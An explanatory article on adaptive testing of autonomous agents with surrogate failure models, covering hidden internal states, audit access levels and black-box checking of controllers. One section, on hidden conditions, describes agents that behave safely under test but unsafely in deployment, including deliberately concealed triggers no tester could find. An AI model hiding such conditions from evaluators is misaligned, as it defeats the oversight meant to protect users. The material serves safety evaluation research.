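# Online adaptive testing of autonomous decision-making systems: updating a surrogate model when internal states are hidden

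## How a surrogate model helps to test an autonomous agent

Online adaptive testing is a family of methods for finding situations in which an autonomous decision-making system fails. The tester runs the system in one situation after another and uses the results so far to choose the next one. To make this choice, the tester uses a surrogate, a statistical model that takes little compute to run and predicts how likely the system is to fail in a situation before it is tested there. The system, called the agent under test, may be a driving program, a robot controller or a player in a simulated game.

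Suppose a taxi company is about to buy automated cars. The manufacturer delivers a car and a simulated version of it but keeps the software secret. The company can put the car into a traffic situation, watch what it does and note whether it crashes, but the company cannot see what the software had planned or stored.

### Why ordinary driving reveals too few failures

By the end of March 2026, Waymo's taxis, which operate in several American cities, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. They were in 0.30 crashes per million miles in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and 0.01 per million in which someone was seriously injured or killed. Both rates include crashes that others caused, so the rates for crashes the taxis caused are lower.

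*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated that autonomous vehicles would need to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. Waymo had passed 270 million miles by the end of June 2026, which is within that range, but it drove those miles on public roads. The taxi company wants to know how reliable its cars are before it puts them on the road.

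Testing in a simulator avoids the danger of physical tests, but it is still slow and expensive. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *DreamTest* that a single simulator run can last tens of seconds. At thirty seconds each, a million consecutive runs take 347 days, and a failure that occurs once in a million situations would turn up about once in those runs. Physical tests are even more expensive, since each one occupies a vehicle and a track.

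### Scenarios, failures and predictions

A scenario, written s, is the set of starting conditions for one test. In the cut-in, a standard case in research on automated cars, another vehicle changes lane directly in front of the car under test. Each cut-in scenario consists of two numbers, the distance between the vehicles at that moment and the difference in their speeds. In *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Feng, Feng and colleagues (2020) divided the distance into steps of 2 metres and the speed difference into steps of 0.4 metres per second, which gave 3,420 scenarios.

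Scenarios for other agents take far more numbers to describe. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework called IRTest and tests it on tasks that include a simulated chase game, in which three predators hunt one prey. Each scenario in the game consists of 60 numbers, which give the positions of the players and obstacles over the first five frames. A grid with ten steps per number would have 10⁶⁰ cells, far too many to test, so the surrogate has to generalise from the scenarios already run.

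The tester must also define the failure event F beforehand. In the cut-in study, Feng and colleagues counted an accident whenever the two vehicles came within one metre of each other. But a failure need not involve a collision. *Testing Scenario Library Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles, Part I* (Feng, Feng and colleagues, 2019) describes an over-cautious car that would pass a safety test but keeps so much distance that it never manages to change lane before its exit.

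The everyday distribution p gives the probability that the agent would meet each scenario in ordinary use. Researchers on automated driving call it the naturalistic distribution. For the cut-in study, Feng and colleagues estimated p from 414,770 cut-ins in a field study at the University of Michigan.

The true failure probability of the agent under test in scenario s is

f*(s) = P(F | S = s)

It can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, because the same start does not always lead to the same end. Other road users may behave differently from run to run. The car may also begin in a different hidden state, which is anything inside it that affects its next action and that the tester cannot observe. Adding up over all scenarios gives the failure rate in ordinary use:

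μ = Σ p(s) f*(s)

Each term in μ is the product of how often a scenario occurs on the road and how risky it is, so a slightly risky scenario can make up most of μ if it occurs every day, and even a deadly one adds nothing if it never occurs.

The surrogate f(s) estimates f*(s) in a tiny fraction of the time a test takes. The difference f*(s) − f(s) is the surrogate-to-real gap. Suppose a vehicle cuts in twelve metres ahead, and the surrogate gives a failure probability of 0.02 when the true probability is 0.40. The gap is then 0.38, and a tester who relies on the surrogate will skip a scenario worth testing. If the two values are swapped, the gap is −0.38 and the tester wastes runs on a scenario the car handles well. The tester can't observe f*(s) directly because each run yields only a pass or a fail, so estimating the gap requires repeated runs even for a single scenario.

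Before the first test, the tester has no results from the agent under test to learn from, so they use results from a surrogate agent, a different agent that does the same job, is accessible and takes little computing power to run. The taxi company might use an open-source driving program. The surrogate agent drives, whereas the surrogate only predicts crashes. They are easy to confuse because the literature calls both "surrogate models". In the cut-in study of 2020, the "surrogate model" is a formula that sets a car's acceleration from the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, so it is a surrogate agent. In software testing, the term usually means a classifier that outputs a failure probability. Yang and colleagues call the two the surrogate agent model and the surrogate prediction model.

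How closely the surrogate agent resembles the agent under test matters a good deal. In IRTest's two team games, the surrogate was another version of the agent under test. For a simulated two-legged walking robot, the surrogate agents used different algorithms. A buyer who has never seen the manufacturer's code will seldom find a surrogate as close as another version of the same agent.

### The test loop

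IRTest's procedure, applied to the taxi company's car, runs as follows.

1. The tester runs the surrogate agent in a large number of scenarios, labels each one 1 for a failure or 0 for a pass, and trains a neural network on the labelled scenarios. This network is the first surrogate. Yang and colleagues collected a million labelled scenarios for each team game and half a million for the walking robot. Because failures were rare, they filled every training batch with equal numbers of failures and passes.
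2. An acquisition rule picks the next scenario. It mostly takes scenarios with a high predicted failure probability, and reserves a fixed share of tests for random draws from p, so that regions with low predictions get some tests too.
3. The car drives the scenario, and the tester records a pass or a fail.
4. After a set number of tests the tester pauses and corrects the surrogate with the results so far. With a large budget this means further training of the network. With a small one, the tester keeps several surrogates and changes only the proportions in which their predictions are mixed.
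5. The tester returns to step 2 and carries on until the budget runs out.

Only step 1 happens offline, before anyone has tested the car. In the experiments on IRTest, corrections came every 5,000 tests, out of a budget of 150,000. A simulator can run that many tests, but a taxi company with one car and a rented track would run out of money before the first correction unless it corrected much more often.

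The older alternative is a scenario library that the tester fixes in advance. Its best-known weakness is that the manufacturer can train a car to do well on exactly those scenarios, as Feng and colleagues observed in 2019 about test lists based on crash data. Because of the surrogate-to-real gap, a library built on a surrogate agent also leaves out scenarios that are hard for the car being tested and includes scenarios that are hard only for the surrogate.

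In the cut-in study, Feng and colleagues measured how many tests adaptation saves when estimating the accident rate μ. They required a confidence interval that extended no more than 20% of the estimate to either side. Random draws from everyday traffic needed 190,000 tests, and a fixed library built on the surrogate agent needed 2,090. The adaptive library needed 121, of which 100 were used to correct the surrogate and 21 to estimate μ. Over a hundred repetitions, the adaptive library averaged 121 tests and never needed as many as the fixed library.

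All three methods eventually reached the same accident rate, so the fixed library's drawback was the number of tests it needed. Adaptation reduced that number in a very simple case. Each scenario had only two variables, everything ran in simulation, and the car was a car-following model with automatic emergency braking. The researchers had also chosen a surrogate agent that differed markedly from the car, which left more room for adaptation to help.

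### Precision, recall and average precision

To know whether the corrections help, the tester has to score the surrogate, and the obvious score fails. Take 100,000 scenarios from everyday traffic in which the car fails once in a thousand times, and a surrogate that flags 300 of them as likely failures:

| | Car fails | Car passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate predicts a failure | 60 | 240 | 300 |
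| Surrogate predicts a pass | 40 | 99,660 | 99,700 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Accuracy, the share of correct predictions, is 99.72% (99,720 out of 100,000). A model that predicts a pass every time has an accuracy of 99.90%, so accuracy ranks it above the useful surrogate even though it never finds a failure.

Precision is the share of flagged scenarios in which the car really fails, here 60 out of 300, or 0.20. Recall is the share of all failures that the surrogate flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. At this precision, the taxi company would see 60 failures by running the 300 flagged scenarios, compared with 0.3 on average in 300 random ones. At this recall, it would miss 40 of every 100 failures if it tested nothing else.

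Precision and recall both depend on the threshold above which the tester treats a prediction as a warning. In IRTest's second team game, three agents must reach landmarks without colliding. Yang and colleagues report that, before any correction to the surrogate, its precision rose from 0.109 at a threshold of 0.1 to 0.148 at 0.7, while its recall fell from 0.533 to 0.297.

The tester also cannot read the scores as probabilities. In the chase game, the agent failed in only 5.8% of the scenarios that the uncorrected surrogate scored above 0.5. This is partly because of the surrogate-to-real gap and partly because the surrogate is trained on balanced batches, in which half of all scenarios are failures. This does little harm to the choice of tests as long as the failures rank near the top.

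Average precision measures exactly that, without any threshold. The tester sorts all scenarios from the highest prediction to the lowest, walks down the list, and notes the precision so far each time a real failure appears. With M failures in the list,

AP = (1/M) Σ precision(k), summed over the ranks k at which a failure stands.

If five scenarios contain two failures, at ranks 1 and 4, the precisions at those ranks are 1/1 and 2/4, and the average precision is 0.75. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scores about the failure rate, which would be 0.001 for the taxi company. Xu and colleagues note this baseline for the area under the precision–recall curve, which is nearly the same quantity as average precision.

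A score means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance. For a simulated parking agent that failed in 1.4% of scenarios, Xu and colleagues measured 0.061 for an ordinary classifier and 0.120 for their surrogate, which plays out the whole episode in a learned model of the agent and its surroundings. These scores are about four and nine times the chance score of 0.014, although both are low on a scale from 0 to 1. Because the chance score rises with the failure rate, a score for one agent is not comparable with a score for another agent that fails more often.

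### The simulator's own error

The word "real" in "surrogate-to-real gap" refers to the real agent under test, wherever the test takes place. It does not refer to the physical world. The distance between a simulator and the physical world has a name of its own, the reality gap, and the two can add up. Let f*(s) be the failure probability of the car in the simulator and r(s) its failure probability on the road. Then

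r(s) − f(s) = [r(s) − f*(s)] + [f*(s) − f(s)]

The reality gap is r(s) − f*(s), and the surrogate-to-real gap is f*(s) − f(s). Simulator results help the tester shrink f*(s) − f(s) but do not change r(s) − f*(s). If the simulated car stops in 30 metres on wet asphalt and the physical car needs 38, a surrogate can predict the simulated car's stopping distance perfectly and still be wrong about the physical car's. All of IRTest's experiments took place in simulation, so they provide evidence only about the surrogate-to-real gap.

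In 2019, Feng and colleagues described the trade-offs between simulation, closed-track tests and road tests. Simulation is cheap, but exact vehicle dynamics and road conditions are hard to model. A closed track needs no model of the vehicle and is safer and easier to control than a public road. Road tests are the most realistic but the least efficient, and Feng and colleagues believe nothing else can replace them before deployment.

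### Where the method comes from

The loop grew out of work on automated cars at Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan. In 2019, Feng and colleagues introduced a method that produced fixed libraries of scenarios, ranking each scenario by its frequency on the road times its difficulty for a surrogate agent. In 2020, they made the library adaptive, using a Gaussian process (a regression method that attaches an uncertainty to every estimate) to learn where the surrogate was wrong. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) mixed several surrogates, because relying on only one may underestimate the crash rate of a car that crashes in situations where that surrogate does not. The paper already used the term "surrogate-to-real gaps", but measured them as relative differences. In December 2025, IRTest combined further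 training and mixing in one framework and moved from cars to game and robot agents. Shuo Feng is an author of all four papers, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

In software testing research, Biagiola and Tonella's *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (2023) presents INDAGO, a tool for testing agents that learn by trial and error. Such an agent fails many times while it learns, and its training log can keep the scenario and outcome of every attempt. INDAGO trains a classifier on that log to predict failure, so earlier, weaker versions of the agent serve as the surrogate. The tool discards the earliest attempts, when the agent acted more or less at random and failed everywhere. It then starts from a random scenario or a recorded failure, changes it step by step to raise the predicted probability of failure, and runs the agent only on the final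 scenario.

Biagiola and Tonella tried this on three simulated agents. Their classifiers were weak by the measures above:

| Agent | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Parking a car | 24% | 17% |
| Walking humanoid | 62% | 48% |
| Driving a track | 25% | 12% |

Although only a quarter of the classifier's failure warnings were correct, INDAGO found 50% more failures than an earlier method that draws many random scenarios and runs the one with the highest predicted chance of failure. The two researchers argue that the search needs only rough guidance from the classifier, and this level of accuracy seems to be enough.

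A method that keeps finding the same failure can look better than it is when failures are simply counted. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) extended INDAGO to search for diverse failures, and found up to 83% more distinct failures for the driving agent and up to 40% more for the parking agent. Xu and colleagues add that a search that starts from recorded failures may just reproduce them, and they counted only new ones.

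They also checked the labels in the training logs. When they re-ran 4,547 parking scenarios with the finished agent, 71 recorded failures became passes and 20 recorded passes became failures, so the failure rate fell from 2.6% to 1.4%. The agent had kept learning after the log entries were made, so the classifier had partly learned to predict the failures of earlier versions of the agent. Unlike an online method, INDAGO does not use test results to correct its classifier. It also needs the training log, which the manufacturer keeps in the taxi company's case.

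## What hidden internal states keep from the tester

A manufacturer can withhold the agent's training log, its architecture (its code, network design and trained weights), and its internal state during a run, such as the contents of its memory or the mode it is in. A tester may have any one of these without the others, and each missing one rules out a different kind of surrogate.

### Architecture, internal state and training history

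Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access to AI systems by what an auditor can reach. With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and observes outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activity inside the network and its gradients, which show how a small change in the input would change the output. "Outside-the-box" access covers background on how the developer built and uses the system, such as documentation, training data and internal test results. White-box access does not include that background, and *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that an auditor with the weights and source code typically still lacks the training data.

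For a tester who wants to build a surrogate, the consequences are these:

| Withheld | Surrogates this rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | A copy of the agent's own network, or a search that follows its gradients towards failure | A classifier trained on scenarios and outcomes |
| Internal state during a run | A predictor that takes the agent's mode or memory as an input | A predictor that takes only what is visible from outside |
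| Training history | A predictor trained on the agent's own log | A predictor trained on a surrogate agent's results |

Building a surrogate from the log requires no access to the agent's internals. Biagiola and Tonella used only the scenario and outcome of each training episode. Xu and colleagues also needed the observation, action and reward at every step, but not the agent's weights or the contents of any memory.

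Without the log, a tester needs many more episodes to find a failure. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid for 300,000 episodes, after which it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Collecting enough of those falls to train a classifier would have taken far longer than training the humanoid did, so they trained the classifier on earlier versions, which fell more often. Using it, they found a failure of the finished agent after a median of 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For a simulated car, the figures were 5 and 1,000. The approach assumes that earlier versions fail in ways related to the finished agent's failures. A tester who starts from a surrogate agent makes the same assumption about an agent that is less closely related to the finished one.

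Black-box access also hides the boundaries between a system's components. Casper and colleagues give the example of a filter on a model's inputs or outputs, which an auditor cannot study separately from the model. In the taxi company's car, an emergency brake might override the main driving program. The company would record the same pass whether the program planned well or the brake stopped the car at the last moment.

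*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for any audit, because it works for any system design and shows how the system behaves. That is a good argument, but if the agent has hidden states, a test shows only how it behaves in the state it was in at the time.

### One prediction for two modes

Let h stand for the hidden state in which the agent starts a run. A surrogate that takes only s as its input can at best learn

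f*(s) = Σ P(h | s) · P(F | s, h)

The sum runs over all hidden states. P(h | s) is the probability that the agent is in state h when scenario s begins, and P(F | s, h) is the probability that it then fails.

Suppose the taxi company's car has a cautious mode and an assertive mode, and starts half its runs in each. In one cut-in, the cautious mode never crashes and the assertive mode crashes 40% of the time. At the start of the run, the tester cannot tell from outside which mode the car is in. The true failure probability is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. A perfect surrogate would predict this value, which is not the crash rate of either mode.

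A hundred runs of this cut-in estimate the average crash probability with a standard error of 0.04, and ten thousand runs reduce the error to 0.004. But a car that has only one mode and crashes in 20% of runs would produce exactly the same statistics, as would a car that always crashes in a mode it enters in 20% of runs. The company cannot tell the three cars apart by repeating this cut-in, however many runs it does.

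Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017) proved a general version of this in *Learning Populations of Parameters*. They consider many coins, each with its own unknown bias, and flip each one t times to learn how the biases are distributed. The flips carry information only about the first t moments of the distribution, which are the average bias, the average squared bias and so on up to the t-th power. One flip per coin therefore reveals only the average bias. If the car enters a mode afresh at each start, each run is equivalent to flipping a new coin once.

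Repeated trials in the same state would help. If the car keeps its mode until someone restarts the software, the company can stage two simulated cut-ins per start. The two-mode car crashes in both trials in 8% of pairs (half of 0.4²), and the single-mode car in 4% (0.2²). In 500 pairs, that is about 40 double crashes against 20, a clear difference. But the company has to know that the mode lasts for both trials, and it cannot observe the mode. With two trials per start, the company can also learn only the average and the spread, which many different sets of modes share. In the coin problem, the smallest error anyone can guarantee shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

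The failure rate μ depends on the hidden states only through f*(s), so a company that only wants μ can average over the modes, as long as the car enters them as often on the road as in the tests. If the car instead drives in the assertive mode 90% of the time on the road, this cut-in ends in a crash 36% of the time, and the estimate of 0.20 is wrong. More tests under the old conditions will only make the company more confident in that estimate.

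A classifier trained on a log averages over all the versions of the agent that produced the log. Uesato and colleagues avoided part of this problem by giving their predictor the training iteration, which would otherwise be a hidden variable, as a second input.

The effect can be hard to recognise in the data. When Xu and colleagues re-ran 10,658 logged scenarios with the finished humanoid, 439 recorded failures became passes, but 406 recorded passes became failures. For the driving agent, 227 failures became passes and 291 passes became failures. Improvement alone would not produce this pattern. Chance may explain much of it, but one re-run per scenario is not enough to tell whether the agent changed or the scenario fails half the time anyway.

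### Watching the first few frames

The usual partial remedy is to give the surrogate a short stretch of the agent's behaviour as well as the starting conditions. For IRTest's chase game, Yang and colleagues described each scenario with 60 numbers by joining its first five frames, each of which takes 12. They also joined the first five frames for the landmark game. For the walking robot, they used ten numbers that describe only the lengths of the terrain segments ahead and none of the robot's behaviour, so the surrogate's predictions still average over anything hidden in the robot.

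A window of early frames can improve the surrogate's predictions if the modes act differently in those frames, even though the surrogate doesn't represent the modes. Suppose the assertive car holds its speed through the first five frames in nine runs out of ten, and the cautious car in one out of ten. If the company sees the car hold its speed, the probability of the assertive mode rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the predicted failure probability rises from 0.20 to 0.36. If the car slows down, the predicted failure probability falls to 0.04.

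In *Provable Reinforcement Learning with a Short-Term Memory*, Efroni, Jin and colleagues (2022) study an agent that has to infer the hidden state of its surroundings, whereas a tester has to infer the hidden state of the agent. They call the surroundings m-step decodable if a window of the last m observations, together with the actions between them, determines the hidden state exactly. In their example, a single image from a robot's camera can show where the robot is but not how fast it is moving, while several images in a row show both. If five frames determined the car's hidden state in this way, only one term of the sum for f*(s) would remain, and the surrogate could learn the failure probability of each mode.

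Learning from longer windows takes more data. Efroni and colleagues show that, in the worst case, the number of episodes needed to learn a good policy grows at least in proportion to Aᵐ, where A is the number of available actions and m is the window length in steps. With five actions, that factor is 3,125 for a window of five steps and nearly ten million for a window of ten. Predicting failures is a different task, so these numbers do not apply directly, but longer windows make it harder too, because they have more possible contents and the tester has fewer examples of each.

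IRTest's window contains positions but not the agents' commands, so it leaves out any plan that has not yet affected movement. There is little evidence on how much the window helps. Yang and colleagues varied the share of random tests and the warning threshold, but not the number of frames in the window.

A window also changes what the tester controls. The company can place the vehicles in the first frame, but the car's own actions help to produce the next four, so the company has to start a run and watch those frames before the surrogate can score it. In a simulator, the tester can limit the computation by abandoning unpromising runs early. Stopping early saves less on a rented track, where most of the cost is in setting up the run.

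### When a window is not enough

A short observation window may not reveal an internal state that was set long before it. If the car brakes late because it stored a faulty sensor reading ten minutes earlier, the first five frames of the cut-in may look normal. They may also look normal if the car made a plan before the test and carries it out only near the end.

Xu and colleagues provide some indirect evidence on how late the relevant information can appear. Their surrogate imagines the whole episode, and they measured how well it ranks failures when it stops early. The scores are areas under the precision–recall curve:

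| Imagined part of the episode | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.156 | 0.210 | 0.393 |
| Half | 0.126 | 0.115 | 0.293 |
| A quarter | 0.051 | 0.107 | 0.154 |
| Score expected by chance | 0.026 | 0.070 | 0.115 |

For the driving agent, predicting failure from a quarter of the episode was only slightly better than chance. The test is somewhat unfair to short episodes, because Xu and colleagues trained the part that predicts failure only on final steps. It also uses imagined steps, whereas a tester's window contains real ones. For the humanoid, a simple classifier that used the same trained model's representation of the start, with no imagined steps, scored 0.205, almost as well as the full method. Xu and colleagues think this is because the humanoid's starting posture largely decides whether it will fall. The window length needed therefore depends on the task, and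 a tester cannot infer it from results for another agent.

Rare modes are hard to identify even when the window contains signs of them. Suppose the car enters a faulty mode once in 10,000 runs, and a slight swerve in the first five frames occurs in 99% of those runs and in 1% of all others. Only about 1% of the runs with a swerve are in the faulty mode, because harmless swerves are much more common. A tester with 10,000 recorded runs also has, on average, only one example of the mode to learn from.

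Finally, the agent may change between tests. It may keep learning, carry memories from one run to the next or receive a software update. Uesato and colleagues assume that all hidden factors are drawn independently for each run. If that assumption fails, f*(s) changes, and old results describe an earlier version of the agent. The tester can ask the manufacturer to reset the car before every run but cannot check that the reset clears everything. With longer records, a tester can try to infer the hidden states from behaviour, but this works only if those states affect the behaviour the tester can observe.

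### Conditions that are almost never active

Some agents might show no sign of a hidden danger until it is too late to prevent harm. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies an agent that behaves exactly like a safe one while an internal condition is inactive. If a random test activates the condition with probability τ, then m random tests all miss it with probability (1 − τ)ᵐ.

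If each test has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting the condition (τ = 1/10,000), a thousand tests will miss it about 90% of the time. The first hit comes after 10,000 tests on average, and a 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 30,000. Srivastava assumes that the tester always recognizes a hit. If the active condition causes a crash only 40% of the time and has no other visible effect, the tester needs about 75,000 tests for a 95% chance of detecting it.

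In Srivastava's model, unlike the two-mode car, the input alone decides whether the condition is active, so the same scenario always gives the same result. Repeating a scenario is therefore useless, and the tester has to find one that activates the condition.

How much it matters to miss the condition depends on how often it is active in real use. Let δ be that probability, and let L be the loss gap, the difference in average loss between cases with the condition active and cases without it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Srivastava proves that, for a tester who draws m random scenarios, the worst-case expected error in the estimated risk is at least

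(δL/4)(1 − τ)ᵐ

The proof compares a safe agent with an unsafe one. Both produce the same results unless a test hits the condition. Without such a test, the tester must report the same risk for both, although their true risks differ by at least δL. With L = 1, τ = 1/10,000, 1,000 tests and a condition that is active in half of real use, the bound is 0.11. If the condition is as rare in real use as in the tests, the bound drops to about 0.00002.

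The large errors therefore occur only when deployment differs from testing. In one of Srivastava's examples, a car is tested with hardly any snow and then sold to someone in a snowy region. A tester who knows where the car will drive can address this danger by staging tests in snow. The tester has no such remedy only when nobody knows what activates the condition.

For adaptive testers, Srivastava proves a different lower bound:

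(τL/4)(1 − mτ)

With the same numbers, the bound is again about 0.00002. In Srivastava's construction, a tester who ran no tests and reported the safe agent's risk would underestimate the unsafe agent's risk by only 0.0001 on average. An error of two in 100,000 scenarios could still matter greatly if the failures are fatal crashes. But the bound does not show that adaptive testing overlooks large risks, and it gives no information once the number of tests reaches 1/τ, which is 10,000 here.

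The proof also relies on the condition being scattered across scenarios without any pattern. Each new scenario activates it with probability τ regardless of earlier results, so a surrogate cannot learn from those results which scenarios will activate it. Surrogates help only when failures cluster, for example when a crash at a distance of twelve metres makes a crash at eleven more likely. The failures of the simulated agents in this field seem to cluster. If the humanoid's falls had been scattered like Srivastava's condition, no predictor could have led Uesato and colleagues to one after 33 episodes. Srivastava also states that the bounds do not imply that typical trained models contain such conditions.

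Still, an agent whose known failures cluster may also have a scattered failure that nobody has found. A surrogate can make a rare condition harder to find if it gives low scores to all the scenarios that activate the condition, because only random tests can then reach those scenarios. If one fifth of the tests are random and τ = 1/10,000, a 95% chance of a hit takes about 150,000 tests in total, which was IRTest's entire budget.

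Deliberate concealment is a harder problem. Srivastava shows that, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, someone with secret information could make a deployed system behave unsafely in ways that no tester with realistic computing power would find beforehand.

### What internal access would add

If the taxi company could read the car's mode in every run, it would need only about a hundred runs of the cut-in to learn that all the crashes come from the assertive mode. It could also notice a dangerous mode in a run that ended without a crash.

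In a neural network, nobody can simply read off a mode. The tester needs a probe, a classifier that uses the network's internals to judge whether the condition is active. Srivastava measures its quality as γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1, where α₀ is the share of inactive cases it classifies correctly and α₁ the share of active ones. Random guessing gives γ = 0 and a perfect probe gives γ = 1. To estimate the risk in deployment to within t, with a probability of at least 1 − η, the paper gives this sample size as sufficient:

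m ≥ (18 / (γ²t²)) · ln(12/η)

For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% probability, a tester whose probe is right in 90% of both active and inactive cases (γ = 0.8) needs about 62,000 samples from deployment and another 62,000 from testing. With γ = 0.2, each number rises to almost a million. The number of samples does not depend on the rarity τ, which is the advantage Srivastava claims for internal access.

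The result assumes that γ is above zero, that the hidden state has only two values, and that the tester already has samples from deployment. The formula is also doubtful because it relies on a correction for the probe's mistakes that does not work in general. For example, if a condition is active in 10% of cases and always causes a failure, and the agent never fails otherwise, the correction with the 90% probe puts the loss under the active condition at 0.56, when it is really 1. If the tester can see the outcomes of the deployment samples, averaging about 740 of them gives the same guarantee without a probe.

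The better argument for internal access is that it lets the tester distinguish modes and detect conditions that have not yet caused a failure. How well this works depends on γ, and to measure γ the tester needs cases in which they know the condition was active. The tester lacks such cases for a rare condition, unless the manufacturer can switch it on by hand.

A manufacturer can allow this without giving its software away. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis on a system but cannot copy its parameters. With this access, the taxi company could run a probe on the manufacturer's computers.

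## Inferring hidden states from observed behaviour

A surrogate that takes five frames as input has no record of anything that happened before them. It can do better if it has its own state, which summarises the run so far and changes with every step. Researchers build such surrogates either as finite-state machines, as in black-box checking, or as neural networks whose state is a list of numbers, as in recurrent world models.

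### How queries reveal a state

*Black Box Checking* (1999) by Peled, Vardi and Yannakakis introduced black-box checking, a method for testing whether a system of unknown structure satisfies given requirements. The surrogate in this method is a Mealy machine, which has a finite set of states, including an initial state. Each state q and input i determine the next state δ(q, i) and the output λ(q, i), so the same sequence of inputs from the initial state always produces the same outputs.

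Suppose the taxi company's car has an emergency-brake controller that receives one of two readings at each step, w for an obstacle warning and c for a clear road. The manufacturer wanted to filter out false alarms from a stuck sensor, so the controller brakes at the first two warnings and ignores all later ones. A clear reading should reset the count, but the programmer forgot to include the reset. The controller can therefore fail only once the same input, w, has arrived at least three times.

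The company cannot see the count. It can only run queries, in which it restarts the controller, sends it a sequence of readings and records the outputs. A learning algorithm begins with single readings and finds that the controller brakes at w and does nothing at c. It gets the same outputs when it sends one warning first, so it treats the controller after a restart and after one warning as being in the same state. Its first hypothesis is a machine with a single state that brakes at every warning.

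The sequence w, w, w refutes this hypothesis, because the car brakes twice and then does nothing. The algorithm now looks for a continuation that separates the situations it had merged. The sequence w, w does so:

| Readings so far | Output if w comes next | Output if c comes next | Outputs if w, w come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Brake | Nothing | Brake, brake |
| w | Brake | Nothing | Brake, nothing |
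| w, w | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing, nothing |

Each distinct row becomes a state, so the second hypothesis has three. The algorithm also sends a clear reading in each state and finds that this does not change the answers that follow, so in the diagram a clear reading leads back to the same state.

A state in this diagram is a set of histories after which the system behaves the same way. It need not match any variable in the software. If the controller stored the time of each warning but never used it, the diagram would still have three states, and the omission would not matter to the company. Unlike a five-frame window, the diagram can also represent information the controller stored long ago, provided the queries are long enough to show its effect.

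### From a hypothesis to a bug

Black-box checking also needs a formal requirement. For example, the company might demand that the car brake at any warning that comes right after two clear readings. *Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Checking for Fast Bug Detection* (Pellen, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025) describes the four steps of the resulting loop as follows.

1. The learning algorithm sends queries to the system and builds a hypothesis.
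2. A model checker, a program that examines every possible run of a finite machine, looks for a run of the hypothesis that violates the requirement.
3. If it finds one, the tester sends the same inputs to the real system. If the real system produces the predicted outputs, the tester has found a bug. If it does not, the hypothesis is wrong, and the algorithm uses the run to refine it.
4. If the hypothesis satisfies the requirement, the tester sends further sequences to look for any difference between the hypothesis and the system. A difference leads back to step 1. If none appears, the loop ends and the tester reports that no violation was found.

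The first hypothesis about the brake controller satisfies the requirement, since it brakes at every warning. Step 4 then finds the sequence w, w, w. This doesn't violate the requirement, because no clear readings came before the third warning, but it leads to the second hypothesis. The model checker finds a violation in the second hypothesis, w, w, c, c, w, which none of the learning queries had contained. The company sends these five readings to the car, and the car ignores the last warning, which confirms the bug.

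If two clear readings did reset the count, the car would have braked at the last warning and the predicted violation would not have occurred. The run would still have shown that a clear reading after two warnings changes the car's internal state, and the algorithm would have added a state to the model for it.

This is the test loop from the first section with a different kind of surrogate. The model checker replaces the search through scored scenarios. It covers every run of the hypothesis, so it finds any violation the hypothesis contains.

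### How quickly the loop finds violations

According to Pellen and colleagues, testers in most applications of automata learning run the model checker only once they can find no more errors in the learned model. To measure the drawback of waiting, the researchers took 77 models of real protocol software and embedded controllers, including Bluetooth chips and programs for encrypted connections. Thirty of the modelled systems came from the industrial track of RERS 2019, a competition for verification tools, and were based on controller software from the company ASML.

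When the full model could be learned, checking every hypothesis found violations with 3.4% of the queries needed when only the final model was checked. It used 27.2% as many learning queries and 1.9% as many queries to find differences between the model and the system. Far fewer queries are needed because a hypothesis often contains the bug long before the model is complete. For one RERS system with 3,966 states, hypotheses averaging 29 states were enough to reveal all five violated requirements.

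Pellen and colleagues had to stop the loop on some systems before it had learned the full model. The loop still found 94% of the violations in the RERS systems, although in one of them it found only three of eight.

They also compared the loop with model-based testing, which derives tests from the requirement without learning about the system. They chose 27 violations in the simpler benchmarks and repeated each experiment 50 times. The loop found every violation in every repetition, using 260 queries on average. Model-based testing was allowed ten times as many tests as the loop had needed for the same violation. It found 19 of the violations at least once, but only seven in every repetition.

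These are strong results for a narrow class of systems. All 77 models are deterministic, and the queries were run on simulations of the models, so there were no noisy sensors or incomplete restarts. Earlier researchers had also obtained the models by automata learning, so the set probably excludes systems that are too complicated to learn, which could well include a driving program.

### Why a pass is not a proof

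Suppose the brake controller ignored warnings from the 1,001st onwards instead of from the third. Every run with up to 1,000 warnings would look the same as a run of a controller that always brakes. However many tests the company runs, a machine with enough states can behave perfectly for the length of the longest test and then fail.

If the number of states has a known upper bound, a finite set of tests can settle whether a hypothesis is correct for all inputs. For example, a controller with at most ten states must return to an earlier state within ten warnings. If it receives ten warnings in a row from the start and brakes at each one, it will therefore brake at every further warning in the run.

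But the test suites quickly become too large. The standard suites guarantee a result only if every state of the system is at most k inputs away from a known state, and they have to try every sequence of k inputs from each known state. With 200 possible inputs, as in the largest benchmarks of Pellen and colleagues, that means 40,000 sequences per known state for k = 2 and 8 million for k = 3. Pellen and colleagues could run these suites only up to k = 2.

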